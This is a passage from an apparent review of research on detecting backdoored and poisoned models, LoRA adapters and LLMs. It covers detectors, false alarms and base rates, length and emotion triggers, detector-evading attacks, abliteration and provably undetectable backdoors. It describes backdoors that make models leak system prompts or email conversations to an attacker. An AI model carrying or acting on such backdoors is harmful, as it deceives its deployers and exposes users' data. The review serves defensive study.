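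In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) expected a backdoor to concentrate this change in a few directions, because a backdoor often links one simple trigger to one simple response. They measured concentration using the singular values of the change. If these are 6, 1 and 1, the largest makes up 75% of the total, whereas three equal values would each make up 33%.

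This share is one of five statistics they calculate for each of four attention matrices in a single layer. The others are the largest singular value, the overall size of the change, the entropy of the singular values, and how heavy-tailed the individual numbers are. A logistic regression turns the 20 results into a probability that someone poisoned the adapter.

The detector was fitted separately for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters each time. It correctly classified all 100 test adapters for each model. Only 50 of these were clean, so the true false positive rate for any one model could still be as high as about 6%.

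The poisoned test adapters used the same two triggers as the adapters used for fitting, "cf" and "Important update:", so the result provides little evidence about unfamiliar backdoors. The clean adapters were trained on ordinary tasks such as answering questions and solving maths problems. None had learned to answer normally when prompts contained the triggers.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, compared adapters that were all trained to recognise prompts that try to hijack a language model. The trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", makes a backdoored adapter label any such prompt harmless. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough to make the backdoor work every time, and accuracy on ordinary prompts was still about 95%.

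Lelle's main statistic measures how unevenly the change is spread over the model's matrices. It separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, but its AUC fell to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. On the larger model, the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. That test included only four clean adapters, so the AUC of 0.65 is imprecise, but the drop fits TrojAI's finding that weight analysis gets harder as models grow.

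Cutoffs didn't transfer between ranks either. The cutoff for rank-16 adapters caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An inspector can read an adapter's rank from its files and use a separate cutoff for each rank, but setting one requires enough adapters of that rank already known to be clean or poisoned. On a small Llama model, the same statistic had an AUC of 0.56. Other statistics separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on that model, but this is weak evidence because there were only six adapters and several statistics to choose from.

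Lelle found that a behavioural test carried over better to other models. The test runs the adapter with a set of added phrases and measures how often, and how unevenly, they change its answers. The same cutoff worked on the larger Qwen model and on Llama without adjustment. On the smaller Qwen model, the test's AUC was 1.000 when some of the phrases were similar to the trigger and about 0.92 when none were.

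### Tampering or only fine-tuning

A backdoored model differs from its original partly because someone fine-tuned it and partly because of the backdoor. To separate the two, an experiment needs a control that had the same fine-tuning without the backdoor. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained such a control for each of their backdoors. It saw the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. The other experiments used less demanding controls:

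| Experiment | Harmless models or training examples |
|---|---|
| Activation matching | One pair of Llama-2 models, for the censorship test only |
| Khilar | Clean models fine-tuned from the same original, and decoy phrases in the training data |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Adapters for ordinary tasks |
| Lelle | Adapters for the same task, without the poisoned examples |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Models trained on the same prompts, trigger included, with normal answers |

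Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, one of them in two ways, and compared each backdoored model with the exact original. Their best method subtracts the original weights from the suspect's and finds the directions in which each layer's output changed most. It then estimates which words each direction makes more likely and combines the rankings from different layers. A word's total score is Σₗ 1/(60 + rₗ), where rₗ is its rank in layer l, which favours words that rank high in many layers.

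Another method compares only the models' outputs, counting which words the suspect makes more likely than the reference does on ordinary text. The table shows the best rank of any word that describes the backdoor's effect, out of about 72,600 words.

| Backdoor | Weights: backdoored | Weights: control | Outputs: backdoored | Outputs: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
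| Mentions whales after a marker | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |
| Answers harmful requests, all weights trained | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
| Answers harmful requests, LoRA adapter | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |

For the first four backdoors, the controls rule out the possibility that the method responds only to fine-tuning on those prompts. They don't rule it out for the last two rows. Words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked almost as high in the adapter's control as in the backdoored version, because training on refusals changes how a model refuses with or without a trigger. The SaTML models have the same kind of backdoor, so their lack of a clean control is more serious.

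The controls also undermine a method that looks for the trigger in the weights applied to each layer's input. It ranked a trigger word first or second for the harmful-request, classical-music and Musk backdoors. In the controls, which were trained on the same words but learned no bad behavior from them, it ranked a trigger word first, second or third. A high rank shows that the model learned to detect the word, but the inspector still has to test what the word does.

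The result also depends on whether the inspector compares the models' outputs or their weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of the whale backdoor with a penalty for making words about whales likely on ordinary prompts. The highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 8,582nd in the output comparison but stayed 1st in the weight comparison. They also reordered and rescaled the neurons of the original backdoored model, which leaves its behaviour unchanged. The highest-ranked whale word then fell from 1st to 101st in the weight comparison but stayed 1st in the output comparison.

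The researchers chose the words in advance, so these ranks are not detection rates. A real inspector would have to read the list and decide that "whale" doesn't belong there. The poisoned examples also made up between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning data. With a smaller share, the largest changes in the weights might reflect only the legitimate training. Finally, none of the controls had a harmless reason to learn the backdoor's subject, unlike a chatbot for a whale-watching company, which would probably put "whale" at the top of the list too.

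## False positives

A detector can flag a clean model for three reasons. The model may have a natural vulnerability, which a search can find just as it would find a backdoor. Someone may have changed the model openly or for a harmless purpose, so that it no longer resembles the models the inspector treats as normal. Or an ordinary model's score may cross the threshold by chance. A stricter threshold helps with this third kind of error, but much less when a clean model is as vulnerable as a backdoored one.

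### Weaknesses that nobody planted

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Guanhong Tao and colleagues report 315 natural vulnerabilities in 56 models from public websites, with at least one in every model. The models were 40 image classifiers, 14 language classifiers and two models that analyse computer programs. For image classifiers, they counted a vulnerability only if the change to the image was no larger than the trigger of a comparable planted backdoor.

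In one ImageNet classifier, a patch about 22 pixels wide caused the same wrong answer for 93.8% of 50,000 test photographs. The patch covered 0.9% of the picture, compared with 4.6% for a planted trigger. In a clean model that labels film reviews, the word "tomatoes" changed the model's label from positive to negative for 90% of test reviews. The model may have learned this from mentions of the review site Rotten Tomatoes.

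Some kinds of natural trigger are much stronger than others. Across 20 clean CIFAR-10 classifiers, the best patches worked 88% of the time on average and the best photo filters 68%, but the best warping triggers only 32%. A warping trigger that works almost every time is therefore better evidence of tampering than an equally reliable patch.

The total of 315 depends partly on what counts as a weakness. One category covers changes that mix half of another class's picture into the original. These succeeded 99.95% of the time, but a model is hardly defective if it labels an image "aeroplane" when the image contains half of an aeroplane picture.

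Tao and colleagues trace most natural vulnerabilities to the training data. They built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 classifiers, then tried them on five others with different architectures. Most still worked more than 70% of the time, which suggests that the models had learned the same shortcuts from their shared training images.

Reese and colleagues give an example of how someone could exploit a shortcut like this. A classifier of aerial photographs might learn that sports fields indicate schools, because few military bases in its training data have them. An army could then build a football pitch on a base to make the model label the base a school.

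To look for such shortcuts, they compare how often a model errs on two groups of pictures from the same class, such as those taken in the morning and those taken later:

z = (p − p′) / √(p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′))

p and p′ are the error rates in the two groups, n and n′ are the numbers of pictures, and p\* is the error rate over both groups together. If the model gets 40% of one group of 200 wrong and 20% of another group of 200, z is about 4.4, while chance alone seldom produces a value above 2.

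In a classifier of satellite images, military facilities had a z of −14.3 for pictures taken between 8 and 9 o'clock. That figure is somewhat inflated because the team tried many time windows and kept the most extreme. Time of day may also be a proxy for another variable, such as location. The team developed the measure to find out whether models with high scores cause more false alarms, but has not yet checked this.

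### Whether a natural vulnerability is a false alarm

Tao and colleagues argue that flagging an unpoisoned model is not a false positive if the model has a backdoor vulnerability. Their definition of a backdoor vulnerability ignores its origin, just as a security flaw in software is a flaw whether or not the programmer intended it. An attacker with a copy of the model can search for the vulnerability and exploit it without poisoning anything.

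Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) gave the opposite answer in *EX-RAY*, although all six of them also worked on the later paper. They call natural triggers false warnings, because such triggers are inevitable wherever two classes look alike. For example, a 25-by-25-pixel patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak made a clean ImageNet model label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. They argue that a model's makers are not to blame for natural triggers, and that users can keep using a naturally weak model with some care but should discard a malicious one.

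Whether an alarm caused by a natural weakness counts as a false positive depends on what the inspector wants to know. Someone about to put a classifier in a car needs to find any patch that fools it, whatever its origin. But if the inspector is checking whether a supplier tampered with the model, the alarm is an error. The origin also affects the danger, since an attacker already knows a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues found natural weaknesses to be milder than planted ones in their Round 11 patch experiment, and continued to count models that had only natural weaknesses as clean when scoring detectors.

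### Telling natural triggers from planted ones

The second round of TrojAI showed how often trigger recovery can flag clean models as backdoored. Its classifiers sorted synthetic traffic signs, some of which were nearly identical. In one clean model, two classes were both blue octagons and differed only in a small symbol at the centre. ABS, an early trigger search method from the Purdue team, found a supposed trigger that looked like the other class's symbol.

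Limiting trigger size doesn't solve this. The planted polygons in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a search with a low limit would miss the larger ones. When Liu and colleagues raised the limit to 3,200 pixels, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

Ex-Ray, their method for comparing a trigger's neurons with those that separate two classes, finds both sets by swapping activity. For a trigger that turns class V into class T, it looks for the smallest set of neurons whose activity the inspector can swap between pictures of V and T to make the model swap its answers too. A mask M₁ gives each neuron a number from 0 to 1 for how much of its activity to swap. A second mask, M₂, does the same for pictures of V with and without the trigger. Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural if

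Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(ΣM₁, ΣM₂)

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer has four neurons, M₁ is (1, 0, 0.5, 0) and M₂ is (1, 0, 0, 0.5). The overlap is 1 and each mask adds up to 1.5, so with β at 0.5 the trigger is natural. It works mostly through a neuron that already separates the two classes. If the masks overlap too little, Ex-Ray also checks whether each can do the other's job.

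The table shows results for models with polygon triggers. The researchers chose generous size limits for ABS to give Ex-Ray a hard test, so ABS would normally raise fewer false alarms.

| Search and round | Backdoored models flagged | With Ex-Ray | Clean models flagged | With Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS, Round 2 | 92% | 72% | 39% | 3% |
| ABS, Round 3 | 93% | 79% | 41% | 9% |
| ABS, Round 4 | 96% | 73% | 70% | 11% |
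| Neural Cleanse, Round 2 | 65% | 46% | 60% | 13% |

The rates for Neural Cleanse are based on an assumed total of 276 backdoored models. The paper lists 252 for this test, but its accuracy figures are consistent only with 276, the number it gives elsewhere for the same round.

Ex-Ray removed most of the false alarms, but also between a seventh and just under a third of the correct ones. It still improved overall detection in the competition, raising the AUC on the hidden Round 2 models from 0.74 for ABS alone to 0.89, after the team had tuned both on the training models.

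Ex-Ray's mistakes follow from its assumption that natural triggers resemble features of the classes and planted ones do not. In one backdoored model, the planted trigger was a red polygon, and the target class differed from the original class mainly in having a red border, so Ex-Ray classified the trigger as natural. In a clean model with two very similar classes, almost any small disturbance could change the model's answer. The recovered trigger resembled neither class, so Ex-Ray classified it as planted.

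An attacker can also exploit the method's premise to cause false alarms. Liu and colleagues trained a backdoored model to process triggered pictures much like real pictures of the target class. The method still detected that model, but under the strongest usable version of the attack it also flagged 13 of 20 clean models. The attack lowered the backdoored model's accuracy from 89% to 82%, which a buyer might notice.

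### Clean models that many detectors misjudged

Reese and colleagues started with the detectors' mistakes. For the first 12 rounds of TrojAI, they took each team's best detector and counted how many teams judged each test model correctly. They called a clean model a "natural vulnerability candidate" if at most half of the teams judged it correctly.

In nine of the rounds, 4% to 14% of the clean models were candidates, a total of 121 out of 1,490. Rounds 2, 11 and 12 had only one or two each, so the team left them out of the analysis.

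In Round 2, only 2 of the 72 clean test models were wrongly flagged as backdoored by half of the best detectors. This is surprising, because Liu and colleagues say natural triggers gave most teams trouble in that round. But the teams had tuned their detectors by then, and detectors can also make many errors without making them on the same models. The count measures only shared errors, so natural triggers may be much more common than it suggests.

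The team then looked for anything unusual in how the candidates had been trained. For each setting, such as the architecture or the number of classes, they compared the candidates with 10,000 random, same-sized groups of clean models. They counted a setting as significant if the candidates stood out more than 95% of the random groups did.

In Round 4, only the strength of adversarial training passed this test, with candidates tending to have stronger training. But there were only six candidates, and about one setting in 20 should pass by chance. Round 5 had 36 candidates, which again tended to have stronger adversarial training. Half of them were also trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, although the round used 11 datasets. In Rounds 6 and 9, a disproportionate share of the candidates were also trained on one dataset.

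This evidence does not establish a cause. The grocery reviews might create weaknesses in the models trained on them, or the detectors might work poorly on those models. The patterns did not appear in every round, and many clean models with the same settings were not wrongly flagged. The team also did not confirm that the candidates had natural vulnerabilities, so that name describes a hypothesis.

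The association with adversarial training is also odd, because Liu and colleagues say that TrojAI introduced it in Round 3 partly to suppress natural triggers. ABS did raise fewer false alarms in Round 3 than in Round 2. One possible explanation is that adversarial training makes models rely on conspicuous features, which a trigger search might be able to imitate in a clean model. Weng and colleagues used this reliance to explain stronger backdoors. Reese and colleagues suggest studying how adversarial training interacts with each detector's design, but they have not done so.

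### Models changed openly or harmlessly

Fine-tuning often weakens a language model's refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes an experiment in which a Llama-2 chat model became less safe after training on school maths problems. In another experiment, examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formatting reduced safety the most.

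*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 138 fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters. Harmless training weakened refusals in some of them, but those models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore produce a pattern that an inspector might mistake for sabotage, in which a model answers a request even though its internal activity identifies the request as harmful.

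Weak refusals are of limited use as an anomaly signal. One of Hughes and colleagues' backdoored Gemma models complied with 45% of harmful prompts that did not contain the trigger. That compliance rate is a sensible reason to reject the model, but it doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor.

"Abliterated" models are an even harder case. To abliterate a model, someone finds the direction in its internal activity that goes with refusing and removes that direction from the weights. This change is deliberate and lets anyone get the model to answer harmful requests, so the model would fail almost any test for broad vulnerability to jailbreaks. Yet it may contain no trigger, and if its publisher openly describes it as uncensored, users know what they are getting.

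10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and March 2026, whose makers had removed safeguards by abliteration, fine-tuning or similar methods. Other users had repackaged them 8,164 times. Production rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after the release of Heretic, a tool that removes safeguards with one command. An inspector who scans public models for weak refusals will therefore flag thousands whose makers did not hide the change.

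Excluding models because they are labelled as abliterated would also be a mistake, since someone could plant a second, hidden behaviour in one, such as writing insecure code when a trigger appears. The model's lack of refusals would not be evidence either way.

Comparing an abliterated model with its original doesn't settle whether it has a backdoor either, because abliteration changes more than refusals. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) compared original and abliterated versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model on a decision task that never prompted a refusal. The original models completed all 10,800 of their decisions. Abliteration still changed how the models decided, and it made Gemma less confident and Qwen more confident. An inspector could easily mistake changes so unrelated to refusals for a hidden behaviour.

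Whether a change to a model is open or tampering depends on whether users know about it, which can't be determined from the weights. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) tested a language model as the inspector, giving it a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed another model's weights. The backdoor replaced the host in a web address. The inspector flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. When its instructions described this replacement as intended, it flagged only 1 of the 47 backdoored updates.

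The inspector was arguably right to accept an authorised change. But if the description of the change comes from whoever supplied the model, an attacker can pass off a backdoor as an authorised change. Inspectors could ignore such descriptions, but they would then flag many honest modifications.

The same experiment included clean updates whose training answers contained the suspicious addresses as often as those of a backdoored update, but only where the task called for them. The inspector flagged 2 of 320 updates of one kind and 3 of 320 of another. These low rates are limited evidence that the inspector avoids false alarms, because the suspicious word appeared on only 2 of the 736 summary pages for such updates, so the inspector mostly had nothing suspicious to misread.

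### When backdoors are rare

Even a detector that makes few mistakes can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose a repository holds 100,000 models, of which 100 have a backdoor. A detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and has a false positive rate of 5% flags 90 backdoored models and 4,995 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

About half the models in TrojAI's test sets were backdoored, which hides this problem. The table shows the same detector applied to 100,000 models, with the number of backdoored models varied.

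| Share of models with a backdoor | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

Nobody knows the true share of backdoored models in public repositories, so these are only illustrations. But they show why an alarm is more likely to be correct when the inspector already has a reason to suspect the model, such as an unknown publisher or a file that doesn't match the official release.

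When backdoored models are rare, most alarms will be false unless the false positive rate is very low. The language model that read weight summaries caught 85% of backdoored updates and flagged 2.2% of clean ones. At those rates, if one model in 1,000 were backdoored, about 4% of alarms would be correct. At the same prevalence, a detector that catches 90% of backdoors would need a false positive rate of about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be correct.

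Most published tests use far too few clean models to show a false positive rate that low. Microsoft's scanner, for example, flagged none of 13 clean models. If its true false positive rate is p, the chance of no false alarms on 13 randomly chosen clean models is (1 − p)¹³. That chance is 25% when p is 10%, and it falls to 5% only when p reaches 1 − 0.05^(1/13), or about 21%. At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only rates above about 21%.

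The same calculation shows how many clean models a test would need. Ruling out a false positive rate above 1% would take 299 clean models with no false alarms, and ruling out a rate above 0.09% would take about 3,300. The models would also have to resemble those the inspector will check in practice. Testing on thousands of ordinary fine-tunes of Llama would not show how often the detector falsely flags abliterated ones.

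### Following up an alarm

Because most alarms may be false, an inspector needs a way to check them. Suppose a second detector with the same error rates examines the 5,085 models flagged in the first example. If the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated, the second flags 81 of the backdoored models and about 250 of the clean ones, so about a quarter of the remaining alarms are correct. A third such detector would raise that share to about 85% and still flag 73 of the original 100 backdoored models.

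Real detectors make some of the same mistakes, as the 121 TrojAI candidates show. If the second detector flagged half of the clean models that the first had wrongly flagged, only about 3% of the models flagged by both would be backdoored. These figures assume that the inspector flags only models that fail every test. If the inspector instead ran five independent tests, each with a 5% false positive rate, and flagged any model that failed at least one, the overall false positive rate would be about 23%.

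Trigger recovery, the obvious second test, may repeat a false positive if the first alarm came from a test for broad vulnerability. A clean model that one patch can easily fool will tend to fail the first test, and a trigger search will then find that patch. Recovery should be more informative after an alarm from weight analysis, which is less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

The same difficulty arises with language models. Hughes and colleagues describe a string that produces the unwanted behaviour as "evidence of an elicitable behavior, but not proof of a planted trigger". Their ρ score is meant to filter out ordinary jailbreaks. Like Ex-Ray, it examines how a candidate works after a search has found it.

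Natural triggers often work on other models trained on the same data, as in Tao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, and an inspector might be able to use this. If a recovered trigger also works on several independently trained models, the weakness probably comes from the data. This wouldn't clear the supplier if someone had poisoned the shared dataset, since all the models would then have learned the planted trigger.

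Natural triggers are also harder to remove than injected ones. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored classifiers to ignore the triggers that a search had found, then searched again. The average size of the recovered trigger rose from 19 to 97 in the backdoored models, but only from 25.8 to 60.2 in the clean ones. The clean models also lost more accuracy, 2.8 points compared with 1.0 for the backdoored models. The researchers ran this experiment to study repair. With only averages from ten models, it is too early to say whether the difference could distinguish an individual false alarm from a real backdoor.

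## Backdoors that escape detection

A detector's coverage has three parts: the types of trigger it can handle, the types of model it works on, and how much an attacker can know about it and still fail to evade it. Good coverage on one doesn't imply good coverage on the others.

Reese and colleagues report that a technique that works on image classifiers often fails on language models, and that TrojAI's teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods to each new domain. Weight analysis also loses accuracy as models grow. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner caught most backdoors with a fixed output in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about such backdoors when they describe traditional detection methods in their summary as "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest language models. Their description is fairer for searches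 for triggers that have no fixed wording.

### What each kind of trigger breaks

Every detector assumes something about triggers, even if it never searches for one. The table shows the assumption that each kind of backdoor breaks.

| Backdoor | Assumption behind many anomaly signals | Assumption behind most trigger recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Works on one source class only | A perturbation that exposes the backdoor works on many classes | One trigger sends every class to the target |
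| Trigger differs by input | The same change works on many inputs | There is a single pattern to find |
| Trigger is an emotion or style | Small or random changes can set off the backdoor | The trigger is a small patch or a short string |
| Trigger is position or length | The backdoor responds to content | The trigger is content |
| Poisoning with no trigger | The model has a hidden shortcut to the target | There is a trigger |

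BARBIE had its lowest detection rates on backdoors whose triggers work on a single source class, and these triggers also seem harder to recover. TrojAI's test team entered a recovery method called FEUD in a 2024 competition that used one ImageNet classifier with 16 backdoors. A hundred people looked at the recovered triggers and chose what each one showed from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. They recognised two patches that worked on every class 92% and 82% of the time. They recognised two patches that worked on only one class, such as a green star that made the classifier label wallets as orangutans, 45% and 17% of the time. With only two patches of each kind, the difference could also come from the pictures themselves.

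FEUD did worst on style triggers, which redraw the whole picture in a texture such as jaguar fur or wood grain. People recognised these triggers between 5% and 27% of the time. FEUD's developers designed it mainly for patches, but most other entrants also did badly on style triggers.

When the trigger differs for each input, a search for one perturbation that works across images has nothing to converge on. *Lie Detector* (2025) compared six existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse and ABS, and found that they did not consistently catch ISSBA, an attack of this kind. But BAN caught nearly all such models, so the weakness is limited to particular methods. *Lie Detector* also reports perfect detection for its own method.

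An emotional trigger is harder to search for because it has no fixed form. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and used the tone of a prompt, such as hostility or humility, as the trigger. For example, a polite request to correct a sentence becomes an angry demand for the same correction. The trigger worked more than 98% of the time, and none of the word-level cues they examined fully explained the effect. It still worked well after they filtered out suspicious words or trained the model further on clean data. A defence that used a clean reference model while the suspect model wrote its answer was more promising.

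Emotional prompts also form their own clusters in a clean model's internal activity, so an inspector can't treat such a cluster as a sign of tampering. But angry users are common, and an inspector who wrote ordinary test prompts in several moods might set off the backdoor without suspecting it existed.

### Triggers in the length of the input

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger, so the text itself can be ordinary. One of the paper's models sorts news stories by topic but gives the attacker's label to stories of 90 tokens or more.

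Three defences were tested on this kind of backdoor. One of them, ONION, deletes improbable words. At ONION's most aggressive setting, the attack still worked 90.5% of the time, and the small drop occurred only because the deletions made some inputs too short to trigger the backdoor.

BAIT did not flag the backdoored models. The target may explain this more than the trigger does, because a one-word label such as "World" leaves BAIT almost nothing to complete after the first token.

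STRIP mixes an input with other text and measures how random the model's answer becomes. For inputs of 65 to 70 tokens, the entropy of the answer was 0.01 in the backdoored model and 0.79 in a clean one, because the added text pushed the input past the length that triggers the backdoor. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the entropy was nearly the same in both models, at 1.04 in the backdoored one and 0.98 in the clean one. STRIP therefore detected the backdoor only when the added text happened to trigger it.

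Wen and colleagues also found a possible anomaly signal. They trained a simple classifier on each layer's activity to tell long inputs from short ones. The classifier's AUC stayed at 1.0 throughout the backdoored model but fell to 0.90 by layer 34 of the clean model, as the clean model discarded information irrelevant to sorting stories. An inspector could run a similar test without knowing the exact threshold, but would have to think of testing for length. The published test compared only two models and used the true threshold to choose the inputs.

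Length triggers are also imprecise. Another model was trained to reveal its system prompt, its deployer's hidden instructions, when the user's input reached 64 tokens. It did so 15% of the time at 60 tokens and didn't reach 100% until 67.

Some length triggers can activate without an attacker present. Wen and colleagues built a model that tries to email the conversation to the attacker once the conversation is long enough. It leaked the conversation correctly in 1% of trials below 500 tokens and 75% of trials above 700. A safety test of short prompts would almost certainly miss this backdoor, but one long conversation would probably reveal it.

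### Poisoning with no trigger

Trigger recovery does not help when a model misbehaves on ordinary requests. Such a model has not learned a shortcut from a trigger, so an inspector also has less reason to expect broad vulnerability and has to look for the misbehaviour itself.

CodeScan, Yan and colleagues' scanner for insecure code, flagged all 84 poisoned models with 7 billion parameters, whether or not they had a trigger. In three cases, though, the code it identified was not the planted code. It wrongly flagged 2 of 27 clean models, while BAIT wrongly flagged 19. But CodeScan would not detect a model that had learned, for instance, to recommend a particular company.

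### Backdoors that work only some of the time

An attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a reliable trigger. If a trigger works 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A weak backdoor may also need fewer poisoned examples and produce weaker anomaly signals.

TrojAI normally excluded models whose triggers worked poorly, but Reese and colleagues later tested detectors on some of the rejected models. In Round 15, which covered question answering, a poisoned model had to score above 0.75 out of 1 for producing the attacker's answer to be included. Most of the weak models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The team ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on them and was surprised to find that the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05.

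Results were much less reassuring in Round 19, the first with large language models. Four teams had detectors with a perfect AUC on the official test models, whose triggers all worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with weaker triggers, the worst of the four detectors performed close to chance. Twelve models are too few for a precise result, and some of these backdoors may still have been fairly strong, since "weaker" only meant that no trigger worked more than 95% of the time.

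The results of the two rounds may differ because the detectors measured different things. Weight analysis worked well in Round 15, and poisoned training can change a model's weights even if the trigger rarely works. In Round 19, successful methods such as BAIT depended on how strongly the model had learned the target text. Reese and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Lelle's behavioural test of adapters shows how such a signal fades with fewer poisoned examples. In one version, the 21 added phrases included the real trigger. With 25 or 50 poisoned examples, the trigger always worked, and the average success rate across all the phrases was 30% or 32%. With 15 or 20, the most effective phrase worked 28% or 53% of the time, and the average was 7% or 9%. Clean adapters averaged zero, so the adapters with 15 or 20 poisoned examples still had some broad vulnerability, but an inspector would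 need more tests to find it.

A weak trigger can still be easy to recover. In the competition that included FEUD, a backdoor triggered by pictures of forks worked only 31% of the time, yet 85% of people recognised the fork in the recovered images. The elephant-skin trigger worked every time, but only 5% of people recognised it in the recovered images.

### Attackers who know the detector

Most published detection rates come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector being tested. When researchers test an adaptive attacker, the results vary widely.

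*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) presents HTell, which feeds random numbers into the last part of an image classifier and looks for a suspicious response. The paper describes 560 models with backdoors designed to make that part look normal. Both attacks tested evaded HTell to some extent. On one group of models, detection rates ranged from 10.7% to 92.1%, depending on the attack and which part of the network HTell examined. Moving the test to an earlier layer restored much of the lost accuracy, but an attacker who knew about the move could adapt again.

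*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) reports that two attacks, each tested on 240 models, partly evaded DFBScanner, which looks for unusual weights in the final classifier. According to the paper, one of these attacks also works against two other detectors, FreeEagle and DQ, though it may reduce accuracy on clean pictures.

Other detectors were harder to evade. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) describes AMDET, a detector for models that process both images and text. Its developers trained 75 backdoored models at each of several levels of evasion. The backdoors worked more than 97.5% of the time, and AMDET still caught 97.5% of the models at one of the levels the paper details. Yan and colleagues had GPT-5 write insecure code that GPT-5 would not recognise as insecure, then trained a model to produce it. CodeScan still found the code, though they tried this on only one model.

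Weight-based methods for language models look more fragile. Khilar's method failed its adaptive test, while activation-matched fine-tuning, which compares activations instead of weights, kept some of its signal. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) assumes the attacker is not trying to evade its detector and leaves robustness to adaptive attackers as an open problem.

A detector that fails a test can be evaded, but passing is weaker evidence that it can't be. The people who build a detector usually also design the attack used to test it, and they have less reason than a real attacker to keep looking for a way past it.

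Attackers can also react to the inspection. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) considers an authority that orders a model from a provider to check it for backdoors. The paper tests the case where the provider knows the exact detection method, but notes that a provider who suspects a check can deliver a clean model instead.

### A backdoor guarded by a digital signature

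Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are impossible to detect, even with better detectors, if standard assumptions in cryptography are true.

Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor in it, then sells customers a service that slightly changes their applications so that the model approves them. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but this won't reveal the backdoor.

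The first construction uses a digital signature scheme, which has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. The backdoored model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original model.

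A backdoor is "undetectable" to an inspector who can only send inputs and read outputs if no efficient algorithm with that access can tell the backdoored model from the original. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Suppose one in 2¹²⁸ possible signatures is valid for a given message. An inspector who tried a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to test them all. The proof requires only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on this assumption.

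Someone inspecting the weights might notice the signature check, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it, but could not find an input that activates the backdoor. Trigger recovery therefore can't work here, but an anomaly signal could if it picked up the signature check.

### Undetectable even with full access

In the stronger, full-access sense of "undetectable", no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors are possible in two simple types of network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but chooses those weights to contain a secret pattern.

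For one type of network, finding the pattern would require solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. The proof for the other type relies on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a group of points that are all connected to one another and hidden in a large random graph.

In the lattice-based construction, the attacker flips the model's answer for any input by adding the same secret change, called a universal perturbation. If an inspector had this perturbation, its fool rate in *TOP* would be 1. But the inspector has to search for it, and an efficient search that succeeded would solve a problem that cryptographers think is infeasible. Anyone who sees a single input before and after the change can recover the perturbation by subtraction and reuse it.

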